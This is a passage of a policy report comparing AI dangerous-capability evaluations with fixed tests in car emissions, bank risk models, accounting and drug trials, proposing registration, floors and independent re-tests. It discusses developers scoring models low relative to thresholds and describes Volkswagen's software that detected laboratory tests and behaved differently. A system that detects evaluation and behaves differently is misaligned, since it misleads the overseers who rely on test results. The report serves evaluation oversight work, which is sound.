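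Some reports that contain questionable choices also contain strict ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used versions of the model without safety training where it had them, chose the harder virology format and applied its most conservative scoring to the long virology task. The company also warned that its next model might well need stronger safeguards and began preparing them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its early warning for cyberattacks and said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. It also published the RE-Bench correction, which made its model look more capable.

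A company that always tried to stay below its thresholds would not have done these things. Precautionary classifications are some evidence because they commit the company to safeguards it could have avoided by claiming the results were inconclusive. They also make under-elicitation less harmful, because if a company applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability, a somewhat low score is no longer enough to avoid them.

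OpenAI's High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex are weaker evidence about how the company behaves when crossing a threshold is expensive. The ratings required safeguards, but OpenAI still released both products. In the displacement model, crossing a threshold costs less for a company that has already built the safeguards.

Developers also use discretion when they classify a model as a precaution. In April 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not classify o3 as High. Three months later it classified ChatGPT agent as High without proof that the model had reached that threshold. The agent's tools may have made it more capable, OpenAI may have become more cautious, or it may have finished its safeguards in the meantime. A rule could require developers to treat a threshold as reached until they can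 show otherwise. Someone would still have to decide what evidence is enough, and at present the developer usually does.

### Motive and the size of the gap

These records are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic may have switched from ten attempts to an average because of a considered view about reliability or because it wanted to stay under 50%, and the system card would be the same either way. Differences in infrastructure could explain much of the gap between its results and METR's, or very little. Companies also made choices that worked against them, and testers without a commercial interest made similar mistakes. The evidence is consistent with ordinary haste and inexperience, but also with a mild bias that nobody at the company would recognize.

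Internal records would be more revealing, because they would show whether a team tried several scaffolds and reported the least successful, or stopped work soon after a score came in below the cutoff. Outsiders could also look for bunching, an unusual number of scores just below the cutoffs and few just above them, as statisticians do when they suspect p-hacking in research papers. That would require many more reports with cutoffs fixed in advance than companies have published so far.

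In the worst known cases, the second score was 2.4 times the first for the older Claude model on RE-Bench, about five times for Gemini, and three to twenty times on CyberSecEval 2. Critics picked these cases because the gaps were large, so the typical gap is presumably smaller. The figures also combine the effects of better elicitation and more generous scoring, as Google's correction shows.

None of the re-tests shows a model crossing a threshold that its developer had said it was below. On RE-Bench, Anthropic gave a scale but no cutoff, and Google changed the score without changing the verdict. CyberSecEval 2 had no safety obligation attached to it. The closest case is Anthropic's set of software problems, which had a cutoff that the model might have exceeded under the older rule. There is therefore good evidence that developers' scores can be far too low, but none yet that a low score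 has let a developer escape an obligation. To find out whether this has happened, an outside team would need to repeat a random sample of assessments with a larger budget and count how many verdicts change under the developers' own criteria.

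## What happened when car emissions tests were fixed by law

European law prescribes in detail how to measure a new car model's carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers have compared these official results, on a very large scale, with drivers' records of how much fuel the same models burn on the road. The comparison shows what companies do when they cannot choose the test but know exactly what it will be.

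### A twenty-minute drive on rollers

Until 2017, new car models in the European Union had to be tested on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood in a laboratory on rollers that resisted its wheels as the road and air would. A driver followed a fixed speed pattern, repeating a gentle urban section four times before a faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. The drive covered 11 kilometers in just under 20 minutes, with the air conditioning off. These controlled conditions made results reproducible and comparable, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), part of a series by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit.

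The rules still left margins. The test room could be between 20 and 30°C, and the driver could deviate from the speed trace by up to 2 km/h. Manufacturers supplied the road-load values, which set the rollers' resistance, and could declare a result up to 4% below the measured one. National authorities accredited the technical services, the organizations that carried out or witnessed the tests, but manufacturers chose and paid them.

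In 2009, after about ten years of self-regulation with little progress, the EU set mandatory targets for average emissions and penalties for missing them. High NEDC results could now lead to penalties for a carmaker, much as crossing a capability threshold has consequences for an AI developer.

### Seventeen years of the same test

Tietge and colleagues compared the official EU averages with estimates of real emissions based on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel use. The last column shows the difference as a percentage of the official value.

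| Year | Official (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
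| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The trend does not depend on drivers who log their fuel, who may not be typical. Tietge and colleagues used 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, and estimated that the gap grew from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017.

The law did not change the driving cycle in these years, so a change of method cannot explain why the gap grew, but the timing suggests that incentives do. The gap widened by about one percentage point a year until 2007 and by about three a year from then until 2015, as manufacturers prepared for the targets and then had to meet them. It then leveled off, possibly because the industry had met its 2015 target two years early and the next was not due until 2020. Tietge and colleagues give this and three other possible reasons, which are that diesel sales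 were falling, public scrutiny was closer, and manufacturers may have used up most of the slack in the test. Many governments also taxed cars by their official emissions, which gave manufacturers another reason to want a low number.

The fixed test had some effect on real emissions. They fell by only 2 grams per kilometer from 2001 to 2007, but by 17 grams over the next ten years, while the official figures fell by 40. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) is more critical of a slightly later period, 2009 to 2019. It describes the fall in real emissions, which was under 7%, as marginal and blames manufacturers for exploiting loopholes to lower their laboratory results.

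Tietge and colleagues also point out that a manufacturer with realistic figures has to spend more to meet its target than one with flattering figures. The case for a common floor assumes this competitive disadvantage, which persisted under a common test method because manufacturers could still exploit the method's margins.

### Tolerances, test cars and technology

The studies that Tietge and colleagues review attribute most of the growth to legal optimization. One estimated that laboratory tolerances and flexibilities accounted for more than half of the gap. A manufacturer could test at the warm end of the temperature range, start with a fully charged battery and follow the speed trace as gently as the rules allowed. Each step was small and defensible, but four steps that each lowered the result by 5% would make the official value 19% too low, and real emissions would exceed it by 23%.

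The next factor was how manufacturers prepared the test car. Another study estimated that road-load values, which represent the resistance a car meets when moving, explained more than a third of the gap. Manufacturers measured these values by letting a car coast on a track and recording how quickly it slowed down, so a light version with low-resistance tires gave a better result. When independent organizations repeated the measurements, they found more resistance than the manufacturers had reported. The two estimates come from separate studies whose categories may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

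Some technology also works better in the test than on the road. Stop/start systems switch the engine off when the car stands still, which it did for almost a quarter of the NEDC. They save less fuel in ordinary traffic, but they do save some, so a manufacturer that fits one is not cheating. Air conditioning and entertainment systems also widened the gap, because they use energy on the road but were off in the laboratory. Tietge and colleagues attribute a smaller part of the gap to these technical factors.

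Changes in how people drive do not explain the trend. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which fits tuning to the test much better.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's illegal software explains little of the carbon dioxide gap, because it affected emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The software ran the full emission controls when it recognized a laboratory test and weakened them on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, it used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The test was easy to recognize because it followed the same sequence of speeds every time and nobody steered.

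Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, exposed the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on American roads with portable emissions equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both passed in a laboratory. After more than a year of questions from regulators, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, and about 11 million cars worldwide turned out to have the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties there. Its total costs, including settlements and refits, exceeded €30 billion.

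Even a careful, independent tester would not have caught this by repeating the official test. The researchers found it because they measured the same cars under conditions that the software did not treat as a test.

### What the new test achieved

The European Commission knew by 2007 that the NEDC needed replacing, and helped sponsor a United Nations group to develop a successor. The Volkswagen scandal sped up the successor's approval, according to the Court of Auditors. The new test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), became mandatory for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It is still a fixed laboratory cycle, but it lasts 30 minutes, reaches higher speeds and has tighter rules for preparing the car.

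Two other reforms moved measurement out of the laboratory. The EU now requires on-road tests of nitrogen oxide emissions. The rules limit features of the trip, such as the shares of city and motorway driving, but do not prescribe the car's speed at every moment. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines must also have a meter that records lifetime fuel use and distance, and manufacturers must collect and report the readings.

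*Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (European Commission, 2024) uses those readings to estimate that the switch to the WLTP roughly halved the gap, which had reached about 40% under the old cycle. For cars registered in 2021, the official gap was 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. The sample covered only 7% of new cars and included too many heavy ones.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives a lower estimate from a larger sample. It uses meter readings from about 8 million cars, weighted to match the cars actually sold, and puts the petrol gap at 17.8% for 2021 and 19.4% for 2023. Its sample and methods differ from the Commission's, so the 19.4% does not represent a fall from the Commission's 23.7%. Even within this dataset, removing the weighting raises the 2023 gap for all cars other than plug-in hybrids from about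 19% to about 23%.

The new test narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions sharply at first, but the gap has since grown again, though more slowly than before. The earlier ICCT studies, based on German drivers' records, found that it grew under the WLTP from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024) reports that official emissions fell by 7.3% over the same years, while real ones fell by 2.3%. Fuel-card records in the Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) also show the gap for petrol and diesel cars growing again from 2022. In the meter data, the gap grew by less than one percentage point a year between 2021 and 2023, well below the NEDC's worst rate.

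Results from a common test are also less comparable than one might expect. In the European Commission's data, the average gap between official and on-road emissions for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32% across manufacturers. Two cars with the same official value of 130 g/km would emit 143 g/km on the road at the smallest gap and 172 g/km at the largest. Differences in how owners drive may explain part of that spread.

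Checking compliance with the test does not reveal the gap between test results and emissions on the road. In 2020 and 2021, German and Italian authorities watched 81 tests of newly made cars, and the measured carbon dioxide matched the manufacturer's declared value every time, although the gap on the road was around 20% at the time. The Court of Auditors also found that the Dutch authority attended no tests in those two years and the Italian authority only two, and that the Commission tested 50 cars itself but did not use the carbon dioxide results to look for wrong declarations.

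The gap grew much less in the United States, which also uses fixed laboratory test cycles. Tietge, quoted in Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, credits independent testing of cars taken from the road, which had been standard US practice for years. The two regions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a fixed test method works better when an independent party regularly checks the product in use.

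### The assumption inside the plug-in hybrid test

Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or an engine, have by far the largest gap. The laboratory measures them in both modes and combines the results using a utility factor, the share of driving that the regulation assumes is electric. In a study covered by the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*, the assumed share was 84% of distance and the observed share was 27%. A car that emits nothing on its battery and 170 g/km on its engine would average 27 g/km at the assumed share and 124 g/km at the observed share.

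The Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 139 g/km on the road and about 40 in the test, a gap of 252%. By Díaz and colleagues' method, the gap grew from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports 145 g/km on the road and 24 in the test for cars registered in 2024, a gap of about 500%. T&E is a campaign group, but its figures come from the European Environment Agency's newest data, which cover 9.9 million cars and vans of all types.

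Official emissions figures fell while real emissions rose. In a plug-in hybrid, a larger battery raises the share of driving assumed to be electric, whether or not the owner charges it, so a manufacturer can improve its result without any change in how people drive. More precise measurement on the test rollers would not have fixed this, because the error lies in an assumption applied afterwards.

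That assumption also affected how each manufacturer's average emissions were calculated. From 2020 to 2022, cars with official emissions below 50 g/km, including most plug-in hybrids, counted more than once in the average. The Court of Auditors estimates that this and other concessions may have saved manufacturers up to €13 billion in penalties for 2020, when they paid almost €0.5 billion. Legislators had added the concessions to make the targets easier and cheaper to meet. Although all manufacturers used the same test, their penalties depended heavily on the rules for counting its results.

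Correcting the utility factor still takes a political decision, even though road data made the error obvious. The EU changed the factor in 2025 and plans a second correction for 2027. According to T&E, the carmakers' association wants to cancel the second correction, and ministers expect to debate the wider revision of the emission rules on October 12, 2026.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

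A developer that knows its test in advance can tune an AI model to it, as manufacturers tuned cars, and the incentive grows the more a bad result would hurt the developer. The European record suggests that a regulator should expect scores to reflect real capability less closely over the years, even if everyone complies. It should plan revisions from the start, since the WLTP took ten years from the first work to its introduction.

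A regulator could also borrow from the on-road tests by publishing the range of tasks, tools and budgets that a dangerous capability assessment may use, then letting an independent tester draw the particular combination. Developers would know what kind of test to expect, but not the exact one. The tester should try conditions outside the official method too, which is how the researchers in West Virginia found what laboratory tests had missed.

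AI has no equally good equivalent of the fuel meters. Every journey burns fuel, so a few thousand cars are enough to estimate the average gap, and a regulator that learns of an error two years late can still correct it. A catastrophic misuse of an AI model may be extremely rare and would do its damage the first time. If a model had been used a billion times without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as three per billion uses, at the usual 95% confidence level. New users or a new technique could also change the rate suddenly.

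An emissions test should also represent ordinary driving, whereas a dangerous capability assessment is meant to find the most that a capable user could obtain from a model, and millions of harmless conversations provide little evidence of that. Usage records could still reveal more frequent problems, such as attempted cyberattacks, but the developer holds those records and would have to share them. For the rarest and worst harms, the closest substitute for a road test is a re-test by an outside party that is free to depart from the prescribed method. Unlike a fuel meter, which records how much fuel a car actually used, such a re-test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

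## Narrowed discretion in banking, accounting and drug trials

European carmakers had to use a test set by law. Large banks are more like AI developers, because regulators let them estimate the risk of their own loans and a high estimate costs them money. In accounting and drug trials, rules also narrowed choices that companies or researchers had made more freely before.

### Banks that rate their own loans

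A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, regulators sorted assets into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. Company loans had a weight of 100% and the capital requirement was 8%, so a €100 loan needed €8 of capital, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models. A lower estimate gave the loan a lower risk weight, so the bank needed less capital.

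Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that before a German bank's model could affect its capital requirement, the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had to examine it. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time over several years. In the meantime, a bank estimated default probabilities for loans in all these portfolios, but only the estimates in approved portfolios changed its capital requirement.

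This gave Behn and colleagues a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted internal models. The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from at least two of these 45, where one bank's loan was already under an approved model and the other's was not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. From 2008 to 2012, estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. At the median estimate, correcting the difference would raise the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

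The lower estimates were also less accurate. Banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% for loans under approved models, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. For their other loans, they predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Banks also charged more interest on the loans under approved models, which suggests they knew about the risk.

Approved models were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though they understated how many would. A method can therefore pass a review of its quality and still be biased. The understatement was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, but banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to an approved model. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavorable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's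 management, out of the inputs. Supervisors could approve a model but had great difficulty checking the judgments that went into it.

The bias was also larger where banks gained more from it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company, and the gap between capital and actual losses was wider under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more quantities themselves. Behn and colleagues calculate that replacing the reported probabilities with actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They describe the behavior as optimization within the rules and do not accuse the banks of fraud.

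Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States by comparing banks' estimates for loans they had made jointly. They used quarterly estimates from 15 large banks on nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, and measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates of default probability averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

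Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. For each percentage point drop in a bank's main capital ratio, the default probabilities it reported fell by about 0.07 percentage points relative to other lenders'. The median probability in the sample was 0.7%, so a few points of capital made a considerable difference to reported risk. The pattern was stronger for private companies, which outsiders know less about, and for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio.

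Unlike the German study, this one did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it cannot show which bank was right. The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital ratios changed, so a permanent tendency of weakly capitalized banks to be more optimistic would not explain it. An AI regulator could use the same design by having several teams score one model and checking whether those with more to lose report lower scores.

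### A floor under the banks' models

In 2017, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, agreed on an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but if they put its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives, it must use the 72.5% figure instead.

Suppose the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion in risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. The bank must count €72.5 billion, so at 8% its capital requirement rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Lowering its own estimate further would not reduce the requirement. A second bank with the same standard formula result, whose models give €80 billion, is unaffected, even if an honest estimate would be €95 billion.

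The German figures show how much difference it makes to apply the floor to the total. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under approved models into four equal groups and calculated how much capital each €100 of unsecured lending would need, first from the banks' estimates and then from actual defaults. If the standard requirement is €8 per €100 for every loan, the 72.5% floor is €5.80. The last column shows what would happen if the floor applied to each group separately.

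| Default probability reported by the bank | Capital by the bank's estimate | Capital by actual defaults | Capital with a floor on each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 | €5.80 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 | €6.70 |
| Over 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 | €13.50 |
| Equal amounts of all four | €6.50 | €9.40 | €7.95 |

A bank with equal amounts in each group would need €6.50 by its own estimates. This is already above €5.80, so a floor on the total would change nothing, even though actual defaults imply €9.40. The high requirement for risky loans offsets the understatement for supposedly safe ones. A floor on each group would close about half the gap. This calculation is simplified, because the current standard formula gives some companies lower weights. The same problem would arise in AI testing if a rule set a minimum for a developer's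 total testing effort, because thorough hacking tests could make up for careless biology tests. A floor for AI should therefore apply to each capability threshold separately.

Adoption of the output floor is slow and uneven. The European Union began at 50% in January 2025, moved to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. It also temporarily allows lower standard weights for many companies without a credit rating, which reduces S and therefore the floor. The United Kingdom postponed its start to January 2027. Canada reached 67.5%, then postponed further increases indefinitely in February 2025. US regulators proposed in 2023 barring large banks from using internal models for credit risk, but did not adopt the proposal after strong opposition.

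In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) note that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks, which makes international agreement harder. They favor simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighting them by risk. They also find that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant.

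### Accounting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts and to return incentive pay in some cases of misreporting.

A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in, because accountants count sales before customers pay, estimate how many will never pay and spread the cost of machines over several years. These adjustments are called accruals, and managers can raise reported profit by choosing favorable ones. They can also raise it by changing what the company does, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. They can have a factory make more than the company expects to sell, which spreads fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each. An auditor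 can challenge an estimate of bad debts but has little basis for challenging a decision to advertise less.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, measured both kinds of earnings management in 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. For each industry and year, they predicted companies' accruals from their size, revenue growth and equipment, and treated the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary. To detect earnings management through real business decisions, they predicted cash from operations, production costs and discretionary spending (such as research and advertising), mostly from sales, and again measured the differences. These differences are only indirect evidence of manipulation, since a company may depart from its industry's pattern for ordinary reasons.

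The absolute size of discretionary accruals was 2.7% of assets above its long-run trend in 2000 and 2001, when the major scandals occurred, and 1.5% of assets below it after the Act. Unexplained production costs rose by 3.2% of assets after the Act, while unexplained discretionary spending fell by 1.1% of assets. Both changes would fit a shift toward managing earnings through real business decisions.

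Cohen and colleagues also looked at companies that had barely reached a profit target, since these were the most likely to have managed their earnings. They combined the three measures of real decisions into an index, in which a higher value is supposed to mean more earnings management.

| Target barely reached | Discretionary accruals before the Act | After | Index of real decisions before the Act | After |
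|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loss | 7.3% of assets | 5.2% | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Matching last year's profit | 4.8% | 2.9% | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Meeting analysts' forecast | 3.2% | 2.4% | −0.087 | −0.034 |

For all three targets, accruals fell and the index rose. But Cohen and colleagues describe adding the index's three measures without reversing any signs, so a company that cut research would lower its index, although such cuts are among the decisions they wanted to detect. Unexplained cash flow also rose slightly after the Act, when greater use of discounts and easy credit should have reduced it. The separate figures for production and spending are better evidence of displacement than the index.

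Much else changed around the time of the Act. Investors and auditors had become more watchful, and managers had just seen executives at other companies face prosecution. Stock options, which reward executives for a high share price, had reached about 45% of the pay of chief executives and finance chiefs in 2001. Once Cohen and colleagues accounted for executives' pay, the extra rise in accruals during the scandal years disappeared. They do not attribute the later changes to the Act alone, and they could not tell whether earnings management as a whole rose or fell.

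Later researchers have questioned whether the displacement occurred. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, support many of the original conclusions but replicated the study with mixed success. They found that the two trends depend on some research design choices and that companies substituted real decisions for accruals less strongly after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, contradicts the original finding. It reports that real earnings management fell after the reforms and stayed lower, while accrual management fell at first and later returned to its old level. The original study is still the clearest attempt to measure displacement after a rule, but it does not settle the question.

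The evidence that company accounts became more useful is also weak. In an earlier version of their research, *Trends in Earnings Management and Informativeness of Earnings Announcements*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2005) found no significant change after the Act in how informative earnings were. If displacement did occur, it may have reduced company value, since *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* links the increase in real earnings management to lower value. Cutting useful research damages the business itself, whereas an optimistic estimate of bad debts misreports its state.

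### Registering outcomes before a drug trial

Researchers who test a heart drug may record many outcomes, including deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If they can choose the main result afterwards, they can pick the most favorable one, like the developer that reports the lowest of several scores. Registration requires them to name the main result, called the primary outcome, in a public database before the trial begins. The main US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

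Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had registered their outcomes in advance, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

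The later trials also suggest how the earlier ones could have succeeded so often. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report that measure as the main result, they could have claimed success in about half the later trials, close to the earlier rate.

Registration may not explain the whole fall. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit. All the later trials had registered, so there is no unregistered group from the same years to compare them with. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to report a benefit.

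Registration also works only if researchers keep to what they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals against their registrations or protocols. On average, the published papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five undeclared new outcomes. The team found discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction in 58 trials. The journals published 23 of these letters, although all five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

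The two studies are compatible. Kaplan and Irvin examined only primary outcomes in large, publicly funded trials, and the journals in *COMPare* also handled primary outcomes better than secondary ones. Switching outcomes also does not necessarily make a drug look better. But the journals could have made the same comparison before publication, and they mostly did not act on the differences. Registration made outcome switching easy to detect, but someone still had to read both documents and have the power to insist on a correction.

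### Where accuracy improved

The three cases differ in which choices the rules fixed and in how easily someone outside could check the rest.

| Field | What the rules fixed | What stayed open | Who checked | More accurate results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Model approval and the formula from estimates to capital | Judgments behind the estimates | Supervisors | No, approved models understated defaults |
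| Accounting | Certification by executives and stronger penalties | Real business decisions | Auditors and regulators | No clear improvement |
| Drug trials | The primary outcome, before the results | Whether papers reported it faithfully | Journals, later outside researchers | Probably, for primary outcomes in large trials |

Drug trials have the best result of the three, perhaps because checking a paper against its registration takes hours and needs no access to the company. A supervisor who suspects a bank's estimates has to wait for enough borrowers to default, and an auditor may never learn why a company cut its research budget. AI developers could, with little effort, register their task set, number of attempts and pass criterion before a dangerous capability assessment. This would stop them from changing the criterion after seeing a score. It would not help if the registered method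 was weak, since a developer can register poor elicitation and then follow its plan exactly.

### Keeping the firm's method or replacing it

Basel I imposed one method on every bank, and Basel II let large banks use their own. The output floor keeps both methods and counts whichever is higher, the bank's own result or 72.5% of the common method's. An AI regulator could similarly require each developer to run a common test alongside its own and act on the more alarming result. If the developer's weak scaffold solved 30% of the tasks and the common one solved 55%, the developer would have to act on the 55% figure. If the developer had found a better scaffold that solved 70%, it would have to act on that figure, even though the common test's was lower.

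Replacing the developer's method would discard that 70% and encourage tuning to the test, as the emissions rules did. But acting on the higher of two scores produces more false alarms. At the selection model's error rates of 16% in each direction, it reduces misses to under 3% but raises false alarms to 29%, if the scores are independent.

The discount in the banking rule preserves a reason to build good models. A bank pays for them partly because they can lower its capital requirement, and the floor limits that saving without removing it. A developer that must always act on the more alarming result has no such incentive, because its own test can only make its position worse. It would do best to run a weak test, or none, and rely on the common one. A regulator would then also have to set a minimum effort for the developer's own method, or offer some relief in return for stronger evidence.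 Offering relief carries a risk. The saving that encouraged the German banks to build internal models also gave them a reason to report low risk.

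## What today's common AI testing documents fix and leave open

The rules for cars, banks and drug trials each fixed something specific, such as a speed pattern, a floor of 72.5% or a primary outcome. Governments, testing institutes and AI companies have written documents about how to test AI models. A common floor would require at least one of these documents to be similarly specific about elicitation, the task set or the pass criterion.

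The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed testing document backed by law. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The Code describes one way to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers testing.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators and builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations.

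By early August 2026 the White House had also completed a framework for testing whether American models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 are state laws on frontier AI. The table also includes UK AISI's own tests and the Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice.

| Document or practice | Elicitation | Task set | Pass criterion | Who tests | What follows |
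|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | "State of the art" and matched to likely attackers | Developer's choice, including open-ended testing | Developer's own measurable tiers, with an "appropriate" safety margin | Developer and, with exemptions, outside evaluators | Developer proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable, and the Commission can intervene |
| Network guidance | Repeated experiments with prompts and settings, all recorded | Existing benchmarks that suit the purpose | Outside its scope | Outside evaluators | Nothing binding |
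| US cyber framework | Undisclosed at completion | Hacking tests | Undisclosed at completion | Developers take part by invitation | Next steps under discussion |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer, with government verification | Developer discloses its evidence |
| UK AISI's tests | AISI's own methods | AISI's own choice | None that binds the developer | AISI, by voluntary agreement | Nonbinding findings |
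| Industry practice | "Proper elicitation", with no minimum | Several benchmarks named as examples | Developer's own thresholds | Developer | Whatever its safety framework provides |

### Two readings of "state of the art"

The European Commission's Code commits the companies that sign it to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's evaluation appendix requires methods that minimize under-elicitation and match both the capabilities of potential attackers and the way people will use the model. Its examples include prompts, tools, scaffolds, further training and extra computing.

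Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It could defend that limit as state of the art because UK AISI used it in earlier estimates. A stricter reader would point to AISI's newer work and expect the developer to keep raising the limit until performance levels off. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, so the choice of reading could determine whether a model falls above or below a risk tier that begins at 8 hours.

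The phrase "beyond best practice" supports the stricter reading, but it doesn't specify how soon a developer has to adopt a new technique. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI explained how two settings had tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. A rival that finished its hacking tests a week later without using them could argue, perhaps correctly, that the settings were new, that they had worked on puzzle games and that nobody had shown they helped with hacking.

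The requirement to match potential attackers is just as open to interpretation. For a biology test, one team may assume a novice with an ordinary subscription and a free weekend, and so test the chat product with simple prompts. Another may assume a funded group with its own engineers, and so build a scaffold, train away the model's refusals and allow many more attempts.

The Code does define one kind of attacker precisely, to protect models against theft. The attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Ten people working for three months would do about 130 weeks of work, roughly fifty times the two to three weeks that METR spent tuning scaffolds for some models. A regulator could use this definition for hacking tests. Developers would then know how much effort to simulate, though matching it in full would be expensive.

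Developers may also use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Low scores rarely do that, so this exception should matter little for the most capable models, although the developer is the first to judge whether it applies.

### A margin for under-elicitation

A developer that follows the European Commission's Code sets its own risk tiers for the main threats. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must leave a safety margin and should account for uncertainties, including under-elicitation. This is sensible because a test score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

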